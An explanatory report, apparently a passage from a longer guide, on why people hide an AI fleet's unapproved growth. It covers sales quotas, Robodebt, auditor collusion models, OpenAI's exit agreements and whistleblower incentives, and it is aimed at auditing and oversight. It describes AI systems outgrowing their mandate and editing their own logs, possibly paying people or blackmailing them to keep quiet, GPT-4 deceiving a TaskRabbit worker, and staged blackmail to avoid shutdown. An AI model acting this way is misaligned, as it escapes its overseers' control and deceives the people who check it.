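OpenAI later gave up other deadlines. After further incidents, it paused the training of its most advanced models and said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, about which its own researchers had raised security concerns. By then the company had a public attack to explain, which may be why it now put such concerns ahead of a launch.

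### Sales quotas: Wells Fargo

People may hide a problem to meet a quota even when hardly anyone profits from it. Wells Fargo, an American bank, gave its branch staff targets for the number of products they sold. Staff opened as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers had not authorised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, and the bank paid $185 million to settle with regulators. Holmström puts the bank's profit from the false accounts at only $2.6 million. Staff benefited because each account counted towards their targets.

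Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents the findings of the bank's independent directors, who worked with a law firm that interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The share of new accounts into which customers deposited more than a token sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, while the sales goals became harder to reach. It then rose to more than 95% by 2016. The bank had slowed the growth of the goals from 2013, but it had also begun to look harder for misconduct, so the recovery doesn't show which change mattered more.

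The report found that employees who broke the rules blamed sales pressure more often than bonuses. Many thought they could lose their jobs or damage their careers by missing a goal. Employees caught opening false accounts had a reason to blame their bosses, but the bank did sometimes dismiss people for missing their goals. An incentive list should therefore include what people lose by missing a target. The retail chain's supervisor gets no bonus, but if missing her order target gives her a 25% chance of losing a $60,000-a-year job, and she would need six months to find another, the extra copies are worth $7,500 to her.

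Higher up, according to the report, retail division head Carrie Tolstedt and her risk officer kept the board from learning how many employees the bank had dismissed for sales violations. The board learned the total, about 5,300, only from the settlements in September 2016. People can hide a problem to protect their independence as well as their income, and the report suggests that the two probably wanted the freedom to deal with the misconduct on their own terms. It doesn't conclude that they wanted the misconduct to continue.

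Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, and her lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). The directors who supervised the report also stood to benefit if it blamed a division's leaders more than the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls the report "in-house" and notes that a leading adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four of these directors. This weakens the report's account of who was responsible more than its account of the sales pressure, since describing that pressure meant criticising the bank's own business model.

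A quota on what AI agents produce would have the same weakness if it counted work from unapproved copies. It might take less pressure to cause trouble, because the bank's staff had to break a rule to open each false account, while the supervisor only has to leave the copies running.

### Savings targets: Robodebt

Robodebt is the older case closest to an AI system outgrowing its mandate. Australia's Department of Human Services used this automated system to reclaim welfare payments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to earn A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If they couldn't prove otherwise, the department demanded money back.

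*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people involved, reconstructs the history. A second department, Social Services, had advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it. After public criticism, Human Services paused the system in January 2017. The Ombudsman, an outside checker, investigated and concluded in April that the system complied with the law. It then ran until shortly after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply.

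The Robodebt investigations agree that officials were under pressure to deliver savings, but differ on how far dishonesty spread. According to a briefing by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the preface to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes public servants going to great lengths to please ministers "on a quest for savings", and dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The Australian Public Service Commission, which examined the conduct of individual officials, found that many experienced people had focused solely on savings and that almost all failed to challenge the scheme as concerns grew.

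The National Anti-Corruption Commission had the narrower task of deciding whether six people had acted corruptly, and it found that two had. A general manager at Human Services misled Social Services by saying that the system would not use averaging, and a senior official at Social Services later misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, and found that he had not asked officials to avoid new legislation. It attributed the general manager's conduct partly to a rushed timetable, pressure from a superior to deliver on time and within the predicted costs, and his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. It found too little admissible evidence to establish a criminal offence by either of the two officials.

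None of these factors is a bonus. The record supports the view that officials wanted to please their superiors and keep to a budget plan, but they may also have simply made mistakes. The Commission quotes a judge's remark that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Some of the officials who said nothing probably had not understood that the system was unlawful, so they belong with those who failed to notice.

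According to Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*, the scheme cost the government A$565.2 million instead of raising A$1.7 billion. Officials had therefore spent years defending savings that existed only as a forecast. For this reason, an incentive list should include the gains people expect as well as those they have received. If the $2,000 a month per copy is only the operations team's estimate, the head of purchasing's promotion may depend on nobody checking it. The Royal Commission recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such budget measures and the sources of their data.

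Robodebt's designers chose the averaging rule in advance, whereas an AI fleet can outgrow its limits without anyone deciding that it should. Robodebt also demanded money from 526,000 people who didn't owe it, so many of them had good reason to complain. It lasted about four years despite their complaints, and the copies at the retail chain would prompt no such complaints.

### Targets for using AI

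An employer that wants its staff to adopt AI may set a usage target, such as the number of copies a team runs or the computing power it consumes. Such a target rewards growth directly. An idle copy counts toward it as much as a busy one, but would earn the manager nothing under an output bonus.

Suppose the retail chain's head office tells the operations team to have 130 copies in use by the end of the quarter, while the mandate still allows only 100. The supervisor can reach the target by starting 30 more copies that reread yesterday's price lists. She is the person most likely to know that these copies do nothing useful, but they improve her score. If the controller asks about them, she can point to head office's instruction. A company can prevent this conflict by checking every usage target against the mandate before announcing it.

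Managers may find inflated usage hard to recognise. In INFORMS's *When Does Artificial Intelligence Trigger Employees to “Game the System”?* (2025), Samuele Murtinu argues that executives often don't know how much AI should improve each team's work, so teams can use it to work less and still look productive. This would also protect the supervisor, because 130 copies look as reasonable as 100 to someone who doesn't know how many the work requires. Murtinu also describes Uber drivers who coordinated when they logged in and out to trigger higher fares. His article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often employees behave this way.

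Murtinu recommends bonuses based on how each team performs relative to the others. Holmström is more cautious about such comparisons because they can harm cooperation between coworkers or lead them to collude. Ranking teams by AI usage would have a further problem, since each team's surplus copies would raise the standard for the rest. If every team had to run 5% more copies than the previous quarter's average, and did, the number of copies would grow by about 22% in a year (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22), even if the shops ordered no more than before.

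## Checking for side payments and collusion

A person who gains nothing from a system's growth may still hide it if someone pays them to. Suppose the retail chain sends an internal auditor to compare the fleet with its mandate. Her salary is fixed, so an incentive list would show no reason for her to keep quiet about the 60 unapproved copies. But the operations manager gains $72,000 a year from them, and he could offer her part of that money.

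### Why a fixed salary isn't enough

The standard model of this problem comes from the economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that he developed into a 1986 article. It describes an organisation with three levels: an owner, a checker and someone whose work the checker inspects. In one example, a factory owner can't tell good pieces from faulty ones on delivery, so a production engineer inspects a sample of each worker's output and reports the number of faults. If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a flat salary is enough to get an honest report, because the engineer gains nothing by lying.

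Hidden payments change this, because the worker can pay the engineer to report fewer faults and the two can share whatever the worker would have lost. In the simplest version, where the owner observes only that the pieces arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer. The result is better for the owner if they have another measure of quality and can tie the engineer's pay to it. The retail chain has a similar measure in its server bills, which rise with the number of copies regardless of what the auditor writes.

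Tirole's evidence that checkers behave this way is weak. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with their workers and told their superiors little. That fits the model, but the foremen may have acted out of loyalty or common sense, without receiving anything in return.

### The price of an honest report

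*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applied the idea to a legislature that depends on a regulator for information about a company's costs. The regulator sometimes finds proof of those costs. It can hide proof but can't invent it, so its only possible lie is that it found nothing. The chain's auditor is in the same position if she can leave the 60 copies out of her report but can't forge logs of copies that never ran.

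Laffont and Tirole assume that giving a regulator a secret benefit worth $1 costs the company more than $1, because the regulator risks prosecution, may dislike betraying a duty, and would usually rather have cash than an expensive dinner.

The condition for an honest report follows in three steps. Let S be the manager's stake, meaning everything he would lose if the auditor produced her evidence. He will pay up to S to prevent that. If a share k of the payment's cost reaches her as value, the best offer he can make is worth k × S to her. She therefore does at least as well by reporting if the chain's reward for evidence, R, satisfies

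R ≥ k × S

With a stake of $72,000 and a share of 70%, the reward has to be at least $50,400. At any lower figure, both of them would prefer some deal to her reporting him. For example, if the reward were $40,000, the manager could spend $60,000 on a favour worth $42,000 to her and still be $12,000 better off than if she had reported him.

The formula assumes that both people weigh everything in money and that she trusts him to pay. An auditor with a strong conscience has a lower k. Many would report for no reward, but paying the $50,400 avoids having to rely on that.

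A company that finds the figure absurd can reduce the stake or the share instead. Laffont and Tirole mainly conclude that the legislature should reduce the stake by weakening the regulated company's incentives, so that it has less to gain from hiding information. If the chain halved the manager's bonus rate, his stake would fall to $36,000 and the reward to $25,200, although he would also have less reason to work hard. Stricter rules on gifts reduce the share. If only 40% of a hidden payment reached the auditor, a reward of $28,800 would be enough.

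Several people may also fund a side payment together. If stopping the copies would cost the software vendor $30,000 in fees, the vendor and the manager could jointly offer up to $102,000, and the reward would have to rise to $71,400. Store managers gain from the copies too, but Laffont and Tirole note that a large group finds it harder to organise when each member gains only a little.

### Why a harsher penalty can backfire

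Many companies would start by punishing the manager. If the chain adds a $50,000 penalty for running unapproved copies, a report would cost him $122,000, so the auditor's reward would have to rise to 70% of that, or $85,400.

If the chain adds the penalty but leaves the reward at $50,400, it makes matters worse. The manager can outbid the reward by spending slightly more than $72,000, and he will, because a report would cost him far more. Discovery by the auditor then costs him about as much as it did before the penalty, but the chain no longer learns about the copies, and they keep running.

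Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, reached this result for shareholders who use an auditor to check a manager. They found that shareholders should not aim for maximum deterrence, even if auditing is free and punishments can be unlimited, because a larger punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer and makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Penalties still matter, since in the same model auditors are useful only if the manager has a lot to lose. But the reward has to rise with the penalty, by 70 cents for each extra dollar in the chain's case. A fine that the chain collects can pay for the larger reward, but dismissing the manager brings in no money.

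Large rewards also create a risk of extortion. An auditor who could collect $85,400 for evidence might threaten to report an innocent manager unless he pays her. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) studied auditors who can take bribes or extort money. They concluded that an organisation may sometimes do best to tolerate bribery but should never allow extortion, because a bribe at least penalises the person who misbehaved, while extortion penalises someone who behaved well. Their remedy is evidence that is hard to fake, which for the chain means server logs that the auditor can read but can't edit.

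The reward also goes to auditors who would have refused bribes without it. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée consider an owner who doesn't know which auditors are honest and must reward all of them for refusing bribes. If nine auditors in ten would refuse any bribe, the chain would pay $504,000 for ten findings, at $50,400 each, to change one person's behaviour. It might be cheaper to accept that one auditor in ten is corrupt, though this would weaken deterrence. That could be reasonable for a fleet that orders stock, but it is much harder to defend for a system that can alter its own monitoring.

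### Adding a second auditor

Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model also includes an outside auditor, who costs money but never colludes. The internal auditor costs nothing extra but may take a bribe. They show that it may be best to send the outside auditor at random.

A simplified example shows why random visits can be enough. Suppose the chain sends an outside auditor after one in four of the internal auditor's clean reports, and nobody knows in advance which. The manager's payment now has only a 75% chance of protecting him, so he will spend at most $54,000, of which $37,800 reaches the internal auditor. She also has a 25% chance of losing a job she values at $40,000, an expected loss of $10,000. The offer is therefore worth $27,800 to her, and a reward of that size is enough to keep her honest. If an outside audit costs $20,000, the chain spends an average of $5,000 on outside audits for each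 clean report.

The calculation is valid only if the outside auditor can't be bought. An outside firm that hopes for next year's contract has a financial interest too, so its independence depends partly on how the company pays and rotates its auditors.

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), also by Kofman and Lawarrée, drops that assumption and has two corruptible auditors check the same manager at the same time. If their reports differ, the one with evidence receives a reward and the other a punishment. The manager has to divide his money between them, and an equal split of his $72,000 stake would be worth $25,200 to each auditor. If the reward and the punishment are each worth $30,000, one auditor faces these payoffs:

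| Her choice | If the other auditor reports the copies | If the other auditor hides them |
|---|---|---|
| Report the copies | $0 | $30,000 |
| Hide the copies | $25,200 − $30,000 = −$4,800 | $25,200 |

Reporting is better for her in both columns, and the same is true of her colleague. If both report, the chain doesn't pay the reward.

Kofman and Lawarrée suggest that organisations don't use such an effective arrangement more often mainly because they would have to pay for every check twice. The arrangement also requires that the auditors don't communicate, and collusion becomes more likely if the same people repeat the exercise. Kofman and Lawarrée then considered sending the second auditor only some of the time. With realistic limits on rewards and punishments, collusion persisted whether second auditors always or never knew that they were second. It stopped when the company told only some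 of them, without letting the manager know which. A second auditor who knows her position can earn a reward by exposing her colleague's false report, so she would demand a larger bribe than the manager, who has already paid one, could profitably offer.

### Payments that don't look like payments

An auditor who searches only for cash will miss most side payments. Laffont and Tirole write that companies can bribe regulators with money but don't commonly do so. Officials can also become lenient out of friendship, or because an industry refrains from criticising their agency in public. Laffont and Tirole also mention a US Defense Department directive that allowed gifts as part of a "customary exchange of social amenities" between friends.

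A future job may be worth more than any gift. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who observed that an officer who controlled a contractor too strictly might hurt his chances of a second career in the industry. No one needs to make an offer if officers can see whom the contractors hire. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) note in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that people often regard such jobs and direct bribes as substitutes. A company that bans only one may therefore get more of the other.

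Many possible side payments are also normal office favours. At the retail chain, the manager could nominate the supervisor for a discretionary award or share his bonus with her. He could support the auditor's promotion, give her team some of his budget, or lend her an engineer for a late project. The vendor could invite the auditor to a conference in Lisbon or mention that it will be hiring next year.

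A promise of silence in return for a favour has no legal force, so the parties have to trust each other. Tirole points out that long working relationships make this easier, and suggests that organisations use consulting firms and move civil servants between posts partly to avoid such relationships. An auditor who will check the same manager for another five years can expect him to return a favour, while one who will never see him again can rely only on his promise.

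A checker may also be paid before she has found anything to hide. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish paying a checker to misreport what she found from paying her to stop looking. A checker who stops looking has no evidence to suppress and can truthfully say she knew of no breach. They found that the owner can sometimes ignore this second kind of collusion, when checking is likely to produce information with little effort. Counting the fleet's copies meets that condition, because anyone with access can repeat the count in minutes. Reading thousands of transcripts of the copies' work takes far longer, so the chain should record which ones the auditor opened.

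### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also use money people have already earned to discourage them from speaking after they leave. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

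The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents from 2023, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. The documents also showed that the company had pressed people to sign within days and could exclude them from the sales where employees turn equity into cash. By 23 May, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had promised not to criticize them in return.

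The clause could have had the same effect as a very large bribe. An employee in Kokotajlo's position would have had to risk $1.7 million in equity to speak, and the threat cost OpenAI nothing because it had already granted the equity. This case differs from the auditor's because the company itself wrote the terms. In Tirole's model, the owner wants the truth and pays for it. When the owner doesn't want to hear the truth, or doesn't want others to hear it, no internal reward solves the problem, so the remedy has to come from outside the company.

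There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the agreements to hide a system's growth. They covered criticism of any kind, and the company says it never carried out the threat. But an unused threat can still keep people quiet, and nobody can know how many former employees had something to report and didn't report it.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden developers of the most advanced AI models to use contracts or policies to stop some employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, or to colleagues with the power to investigate. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer in another department who notices extra copies, and it does not cover reports to the press. A company judging its own position should therefore read its exit, severance and share agreements as well as its whistleblowing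 policy.

### Could an AI system pay people itself?

There is no known case of an AI system paying staff to hide its growth. This is only mildly reassuring, because both sides would have a motive to keep such a payment secret and companies have had little reason to look for one.

AI systems can already give people things of value. The wholesaler's system spends up to £5,000 a day, so even without a bank account it could place orders with a buyer's relative. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers wallets that let AI agents make payments directly. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, advertises people whom AI agents can hire for errands.

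Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Employees there talked it into discounts and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. They did not keep quiet about anything in return, so the episode shows only that an AI system with a budget can be careless with it.

The other evidence comes from tests. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the evaluators who later became METR tested whether it could get help from people. GPT-4 persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The evaluators set up the exercise and carried out some steps themselves, and the worker didn't know the customer was a machine.

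Threats can also keep people silent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. These tests were also staged, so they don't show how often a system in ordinary use would try this. But if a system could credibly threaten to reveal something that would cost the auditor $60,000, a reward of $50,400 would no longer be enough to make her report.

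Arbel and colleagues want the law to create an "algorithmic corporation", owned by humans and run by AI systems, which would make it easier for AI systems to pay people lawfully. The corporation could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. Existing law is an obstacle in some places. Delaware, for instance, requires company directors to be human. They argue that an AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, which would give the systems running such a company a reason to guard its resources. If that is right, a system might also have a reason to pay for silence about its growth, but this is speculation about future systems.

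The proposal could also make payments easier to trace. Every contract or transfer would need a secure digital certificate linking it to the corporation and its human owners, so an auditor could search for payments to employees. Favours would not appear in these records. Suppose an AI system writes a supervisor's weekly reports, and she says nothing about its extra permissions because she would lose that help if she reported them. This is an ordinary incentive to stay quiet, like a bonus, because the system has made no bargain with her. It would become a side payment only if the system made its help conditional on her silence.

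The retail chain can guard against both at little cost. It can use its mandate to forbid the fleet from giving money, discounts or work to anyone who checks the fleet, and it can have a person outside the operations team approve every new payee.

### Warning signs for an auditor

People rarely write down that a favour is in return for silence, so an auditor has to compare records from different departments, especially their dates. A promotion means little alone, but it is worth asking about if it came two weeks after a lenient report and the manager who benefited from the report recommended it.

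| Warning sign | Records to compare | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor finds far fewer breaches than colleagues do on similar systems | Findings by auditor, server bills | Her systems are better run |
| Reviews become shorter shortly before a system grows | Access logs, dates on which copies started | Her workload increased |
| An award, gift or promotion follows a clean report | Personnel files, gift register, names of nominators | She earned it |
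| A checker joins the vendor or the team she audited | Leaving dates, declared job talks, her last reports | Few employers need her skills |
| The AI system pays someone with links to staff | Payee bank details, payroll, declared interests | A relative won a fair tender |
| An exit payment depends on general silence | Severance and share agreements | The terms protect trade secrets |

Each of these signs will also appear among honest people. Suppose a company has 200 pairs of checkers and managers, and ten of the pairs have a secret arrangement. If a warning sign appears in 60% of the corrupt pairs and 10% of the honest ones, it will appear in six corrupt pairs and 19 honest ones, so only 24% of the pairs under suspicion would be corrupt.

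A second, independent sign helps a great deal. With the same percentages, both signs would appear in an average of 3.6 corrupt pairs and 1.9 honest ones, so about 65% of the pairs with both would be corrupt. That is still too uncertain for an accusation, but is a good reason to have a different auditor repeat the review before either member of the pair learns of it.

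## Predicting whether someone who notices will report

Most people who notice an AI system's growth are never offered money to keep quiet. They may stay silent anyway, because they expect the harm to themselves to outweigh anything a report would achieve. A company can estimate whether a witness will report by putting rough numbers on what she expects to happen.

### The witness's calculation

Suppose an engineer at the retail chain discovers that the 60 unapproved copies can now edit their own logs. If she weighs only costs and benefits, she will report them when

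a × V + R > r × C + G

Here a is the chance that someone acts on her report, V is the most she would pay to see the growth stopped, and R is any reward. V includes her concern for other people and her conscience. The chance of retaliation is r, C is what retaliation would cost her, and G is what she gives up once the growth comes to light.

She would pay $100,000 and thinks there is a 30% chance the chain would act. There is no reward. She puts the chance of losing her job at 60% and the cost of losing it at $150,000. The chain also cancels the team's bonuses as soon as anyone reports a breach, which would cost her $10,000.

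Value of reporting: 0.3 × $100,000 = $30,000

Cost of reporting: 0.6 × $150,000 + $10,000 = $100,000

She stays silent. If the chain could reduce the chance of retaliation to 10%, the cost would fall to $25,000 and she would report.

No other single change works as well. If she could keep the bonus, reporting would still cost her $90,000. Even if she were certain that the chain would act, the report would be worth $100,000, which only equals its cost. But once retaliation is rare, her own gain can decide whether she reports. At a 10% chance of retaliation, she would stay silent if reporting meant losing more than $15,000, as it might just before a deadline bonus is due.

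A company can find most of these quantities in its own records.

| Quantity | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Chance that someone acts | The last 20 warnings, and how many led to a change |
| Value of stopping the growth | What the growth could damage, and whom it could hurt |
| Chance of retaliation | Pay, promotions and departures of earlier reporters, compared with similar colleagues |
| Cost of retaliation | Salary, unvested shares and the time it takes to find a similar job |
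| Gains given up | The incentive list |

The engineer decides whether to report based on what she believes will happen, which may differ from what the records show. A company that has never punished anyone for reporting gains little from that record if staff expect punishment, so it should also ask them anonymously what they expect.

Employees judge whether a report will lead to action by what happened after earlier warnings. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, employees had been telling OpenAI's leaders and board since before late 2022 that outsiders could easily obtain the company's secrets. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and one source said that an executive had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August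 2026. Although the warnings were about spies and thieves, not AI systems, an employee who had watched them go unanswered for more than three years could reasonably think it unlikely that anyone would act on hers.

### When each witness waits for another

If several people notice the same growth, each may hope that someone else will report it. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but only those who act bear the burden.

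Let b be what a report is worth to each witness, whoever makes it, and let c be the smaller amount that it costs the person who makes it. Suppose that n witnesses are alike and can't coordinate. In equilibrium, each stays silent with a probability q that makes reporting and waiting equally attractive. Reporting brings b − c. Waiting brings b unless all the others stay silent too, which has a probability of qⁿ⁻¹. Therefore

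b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

and the chance that nobody reports is

qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If reporting costs half of what it is worth, the results are:

| Witnesses | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 84% | 42% |
| 10 | 93% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

This can keep the engineer from reporting even after the chain has made retaliation rare. A report by anyone is worth $30,000 − $10,000 = $20,000 to her, since she loses her $10,000 bonus whoever reports the copies. If she reports them herself, retaliation costs her an expected $15,000. She would still report if she were the only witness. With one colleague in the same position, each stays silent with probability 0.75, so there is a 56% chance that neither reports (0.75² ≈ 0.56).

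Real groups seem to do better than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), Goeree, Holt and Smith found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as expected, but larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. Colleagues can also talk to each other and may agree to report together. But a company would be unwise to assume that ten witnesses make a report ten times as likely. It would do better to reduce the burden of reporting. If that burden were a tenth of the benefit, the chance that nobody reports would, in theory, be 1% with two witnesses and about 8% with ten.

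### What happened to people who reported

The engineer's 60% chance of retaliation is close to a figure from real cases. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, recording details from interviews, news reports and academic work.

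| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they exposed | At least 90% |
| Had moral reasons, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had taken part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Faced social pressure not to report | 47–77% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
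| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |

The ranges reflect missing information. The lower figure counts every unclear case as a "no" and the higher figure counts it as a "yes".

These results are better evidence of what reporters worry about than of how often people report. All 30 people in the sample spoke up, so it can't show how many others noticed something similar and kept quiet. The sample also favours famous cases, which Beri and Baker think partly explains why so few people in it sought anonymity, since a named whistleblower makes a better news story. The same bias may inflate the retaliation figure, because a dismissal is more likely to make the news than a quiet correction. With only 30 cases, chance could also move that figure by about 18 percentage points in either direction. A company should therefore use its own record in the calculation where it has one.

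Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. An organisation may therefore get an early chance to deal with a problem privately, but lose that chance if it ignores the first report.

The strong moral motives suggest that V can be very large for some people. Beri and Baker mention a separate study of 26 people who reported pharmaceutical companies under a law that could pay them a share of the money recovered. Even these people most often gave integrity, justice and altruism as their reasons, and half developed stress-related health problems. But people with weaker consciences may have stayed silent, in which case neither study would include them.

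Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) avoided part of this problem in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by starting with frauds instead of whistleblowers. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

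Employees were therefore the more productive source, but other people exposed five out of six frauds. Some employees probably knew about many of those frauds and said nothing. The study can't show how often this happened, and it leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

### Do people object less when a machine does the work?

An AI system could also change V if people find misconduct less objectionable when a machine carries it out. Experiments suggest that people behave worse when they give the orders to a machine. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12–16% were honest when they could give an AI system a general goal, such as putting profit ahead of accuracy.

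Witnesses seem to apply the same standard to people and AI systems. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) used a similar task in which false reports could cost a charity money. They had 600 people tell either a person or an AI system how strongly to favour profit over accuracy. The charity lost more when the work went to an AI system.

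The researchers then gave 300 observers the chance to flag an instruction. Flagging cost the observer something, but the person who had given the instruction lost their gain and the charity benefited. Observers flagged worse instructions more often, and it made no difference whether a person or a machine had received them. Because people gave the AI systems worse instructions, observers flagged those instructions more often, enough to cancel out the additional harm.

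The experiment made reporting unusually easy. Every flag led to action, and the observers knew what they would lose by flagging. They were third parties, whereas the engineer works for the people she would report. She may also have no written instruction to object to, since a fleet can grow without one. The result is a reason to worry less about people being especially tolerant of machines and more about fear, the belief that reporting is futile, and personal gain.

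### What staff learn from a dismissal

Staff judge the risk of retaliation largely by what happened to people who spoke up before them. OpenAI's employees had a prominent case to consider in October 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

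All three had also raised concerns inside the company that new model designs would hide more of a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI began looking for a leak after a news site reported on 1 September that its GPT-6 Astra used a technique of this kind. The company suspected the three of giving secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the messaging app Signal. A week later, OpenAI dismissed them.

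Their accounts differ from the company's. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details and not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by supporters of AI whistleblowers, she still had access because the company had not acted on her request to remove it, and she reported the mistake within minutes. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies giving any to reporters.

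OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, mentions a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. The company has not explained what the breach was and says it generally keeps such matters private. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the use of Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the firings, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself.

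Nothing made public by late November 2026 settles the dispute. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't easily publish, or it may have used its secrecy rules to remove critics. Colleagues deciding whether to report something can't tell which is true, and that uncertainty may be enough to keep them from reporting.

The retail chain shows how. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the chain punishes people who report. If it does, a reporter has a 60% chance of losing their job. If it doesn't, the chance is 5%, for unrelated reasons. The danger she sees is:

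0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10.5%

That is below her break-even point of about 13%, so she would report. Then a colleague who reported a different breach loses his job, and the chain doesn't explain why. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, the chance that the chain punishes reporters rises to 0.06 ÷ 0.105 ≈ 57%. Her estimate of the danger rises to 36%, so she stays silent, even if the colleague deserved to lose his job.

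Trust takes longer to recover. If the next person to report keeps their job, her estimate of the danger falls only to about 25%. She would report again only after three reporters in a row had kept their jobs, and the first of them would have to report when the estimated danger was still 36%.

Some evidence of this effect comes from OpenAI. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. Some employees may also remember April 2024, when the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as described in Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner disputes that account, saying he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press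 Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

A company can limit the damage without disclosing personnel details. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for saying little, but supports the request in the researchers' letter for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. With such rules, an employee could know before a conversation whether she might be fired for it.

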